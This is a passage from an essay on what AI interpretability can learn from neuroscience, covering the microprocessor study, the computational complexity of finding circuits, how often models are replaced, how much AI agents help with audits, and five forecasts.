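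They knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. Students of electrical engineering learn that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, perhaps by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. They also learn that the part that adds consists of simple adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

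| Method | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with recognisable jobs | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Disabling each transistor in turn | 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Comparing spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
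| Looking for patterns across 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones across the group | Simple interactions can produce this |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms much like a brain's | The rhythms are a by-product |
| Testing whether one region's past predicts another's future (Granger causality) | Some real influences between regions | It missed a real influence in Pitfall |
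| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns that followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real but reveal little about the computation |

Jonas and Kording's work on a microprocessor shows how easily a clean experiment can mislead. They disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Some transistors mattered only in Donkey Kong. These transistors do general jobs, such as forming part of an adder, but someone who knew nothing about processors might conclude that they are specific to that game.

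Jonas and Kording concluded that more data wouldn't be enough for neuroscience without better ways to analyse it. But they describe their study as a test of the naive use of these methods. They think disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. They also think they could have searched for adders if they had started from a theory that included them. Interpretability researchers can control the input precisely, for instance by changing only "Dallas" to "San Francisco" in a prompt. The study therefore shows that full access isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that access is of little use.

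Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, so Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers to test the tools on trained networks. The units in these networks add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do, and nobody designed the weights by hand. Such tests have found that strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance, which added to the doubts about single-unit selectivity. Lindsay and David Bau developed the proposal in a 2023 paper, and Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* quotes their view that testing the tools this way would be "a much-needed test of the abilities of these tools".

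Lindsay disagrees with Jonas and Kording about the value of testing a method on a system that is already understood. Researchers who know the answer may be guided by it and credit the method. They also tend to build test systems with the kind of simple mechanism they expect to find. She would rather use a method to form a hypothesis about a network that nobody understands, then test the hypothesis with a new experiment. This is a good safeguard, but a correct prediction may fit several explanations, as in the tiny network with units A and B. Tests on planted mechanisms can show when a researcher has accepted the wrong explanation, so the field needs both kinds of test. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) sides with Jonas and Kording and suggests testing the tools of tinnitus research on fully known systems, even trivial ones.

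In 2024 Lindsay argued for merging the study of brains and artificial networks into one field, and told The Transmitter that neuroscience would probably benefit the most. If so, neuroscientists may learn from interpretability which of their tools work.

### How hard the search can get

Even with well-designed experiments, finding a circuit might take too many of them. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, imagines an experimenter who knows an animal's complete wiring and can stimulate or silence any set of neurons. The experimenter wants, for example, a set of a given size that can produce some behaviour with every other neuron silenced. A worm with 300 neurons has

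2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

possible sets, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A clever experimenter could skip most of them. But Ramaswamy argues that no method can always avoid an exponential number of experiments unless P = NP. That equation means that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly, which most experts doubt. (Strictly, if P and NP differ, this rules out only methods whose cost grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of neurons. Ruling out everything short of exponential growth takes a stronger assumption, which many experts also accept.)

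Animals also don't live long enough for many experiments. A mouse that reaches the age of two lives for about 63 million seconds and has about 70 million neurons, so there isn't time for even a one-second experiment on each neuron. Researchers can avoid this limit with artificial networks by running many copies for as long as they like, but that helps little against exponential growth.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied artificial networks directly. They think Ramaswamy's model of a network is too general to inform circuit discovery, and they analysed computing time instead of the number of experiments. They proved that, in simple layered networks, finding a small set of units that reproduces an output by itself is intractable in the worst case, as is finding a small set to ablate or patch to change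 the output. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither do the kinds of approximate answer they considered.

Finding a circuit that works on every input is even harder than finding one that works on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits pass a test on one dataset and fail on others.

They also found an easier problem that is still useful. It asks for a circuit that works and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it. One way to find such a circuit is to put the units in any order and keep only the first half. If the network still gives the right output, try the first quarter, and if it doesn't, try the first three-quarters. Assuming that the whole network works and an empty one doesn't, this search will find a point where a single unit makes the difference. For a million units it takes about

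log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 tests

The resulting circuit may include thousands of units that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated search, which deletes one component at a time, is suited to finding such circuits rather than the smallest ones.

The theorems about finding circuits concern the worst case, so typical networks may be easier than The Transmitter implies when it calls the barriers "insurmountable". Ramaswamy accepts that they may be easier, but worries that his hard cases look rather simple. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training could give networks a helpful structure, but say the evidence is against it because existing searches often give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, since a search can also fail because the search program is poor or because several circuits fit equally well.

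More encouragingly, they also show that several of the hard problems, when restricted to known inputs, can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that is also intractable in the worst case but that programs often solve well in practice. Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. For example, the best circuits in MIB reproduced GPT-2's behaviour on the "Mary and John" sentences almost exactly. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a search that is provably faster than intervention-based ones under some conditions. None of this guarantees that a search has found the circuit the network uses, and one of MIB's best methods did poorly on a planted circuit.

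### Models change faster than mice

Mouse brains are the same in 2026 as they were in 1986 for nearly every purpose, but developers often replace a language model within a year or two. Most interpretability tools then need some rebuilding for the new model.

| Tool | What researchers redo | What they can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train the classifier | The labelled examples |
| Steering direction | Calculate the direction | The contrasting prompts |
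| Sparse autoencoder | Train the dictionary and label its features | The design and training code |
| Circuit | Search for the components | The task, prompts and scoring rule |
| Attribution graph | Train the substitute and trace each prompt | The tracing method |
| Planted behaviour | Train it into the new model | The training text |

A probe or a steering direction takes much less compute to rebuild than a suite of SAEs, so when models are replaced often, the simpler tools have an advantage even when they explain less.

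Neuroscientists have to sort the spikes again for every recording and get GCaMP into the neurons of every new mouse, but they can still build on earlier work because one mouse's brain regions and cell types closely resemble another's. Researchers know much less about what two artificial networks have in common, even when the networks perform the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares 30 small networks that all reached 100% accuracy. By one criterion, the circuit for the task had two components in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In a language model, a circuit grew from two components to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training.

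Some apparent differences between models will come from the analysis. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour depending on how they search. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to use the same procedure on both and repeat it on each. Two networks can also run the same algorithm on circuits of different sizes. Hu and colleagues' evidence that algorithms recur is still the best reason to expect some findings to last.

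A model with public weights can also be a very stable object of study. GPT-2 was released in 2019 and researchers still use it. Its copies are all identical, unlike mice of a single strain. But a finding about GPT-2 may not be true of the models people use now. Neuroscientists take a similar risk when they study mice to learn about people, but neither species changes much during the research.

### How much of the work AI agents do

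Many delays in neuroscience are physical, such as training animals or slicing tissue. An ablation in an artificial network may take seconds, so the pace depends more on how quickly researchers can interpret one experiment and choose the next. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) identifies the manual work of designing interventions and analysing circuits as a limit on the field.

AI agents can already do some of this work. In the AuditBench tests, the AI investigator completed 896 audits with each tool. At one working day per audit, a person would have needed more than three years for each tool's audits. But the agent was unreliable, even when its tools produced good evidence.

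People had also built the tools, planted the behaviours and decided what counted as a correct answer. It is much harder to choose something worth explaining in an ordinary model, explain it and show that the explanation is right.

Agents will probably help most where a program can score the results. Researchers developing GCaMP could screen hundreds of sensors because they could compare them using a camera and a few numbers. An agent could improve a circuit-finding program in the same way by testing each version on a benchmark. Without a reliable score, an agent could label a million features, but people would have to check every label. Extra speed also does little for an exhaustive search over sets of components, because each additional component doubles the number of sets. Working a million times as fast allows a search over only about 20 more components.

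People therefore no longer limit the speed of all interpretability research, but they still largely determine how quickly an explanation can be trusted. The experience of neuroscience is most relevant to establishing that trust.

### Five predictions

The history supports the following predictions for roughly the next five years. Each depends on a condition that may not hold.

1. Tools that researchers can check against ground truth will improve steadily, and researchers will replace those they judge only by whether the output makes sense. This assumes that the tests stay fixed and resemble real use. The prediction would be wrong if scores on planted circuits and hidden behaviours barely rose despite sustained work, or if the main method in 2031 was one that nobody had tested this way. The part about replacement is less certain, because fMRI flourished for 25 years before anyone thoroughly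 checked its false-positive rates.

2. Claims about a procedure, such as copying a name to the end of a sentence, will hold in new models more often than claims about particular features or groups of components. The condition is that developers keep using similar architectures. Researchers could refute this by looking for a range of published procedures in a dozen unrelated models and finding most of them in only one or two.

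3. Correlations between an internal measurement and a capability will shrink when researchers test more models, as correlations between brains and traits did. This should happen if the original studies used only ten or so models and were more likely to be published when the result was significant. If repeats on new models gave correlations as large as the originals on average, the prediction would fail.

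4. AI agents will speed up the engineering of tools before they speed up the explanation of models. That follows only while there are good automatic scores for tools and none for explanations. It would be false if agents' explanations of naturally occurring behaviours predicted the results of new interventions as well as experts' explanations do, while agents had still not produced better tools.

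5. Full access will give researchers dependable answers to narrow questions but no complete account of a leading model. A theory that told them what to look for, as knowledge of adders would have done for the chip, could change this. The clearest refutation would be an account short enough for a person to follow that correctly predicted how the whole model responds to new inputs and to interventions chosen by its critics.
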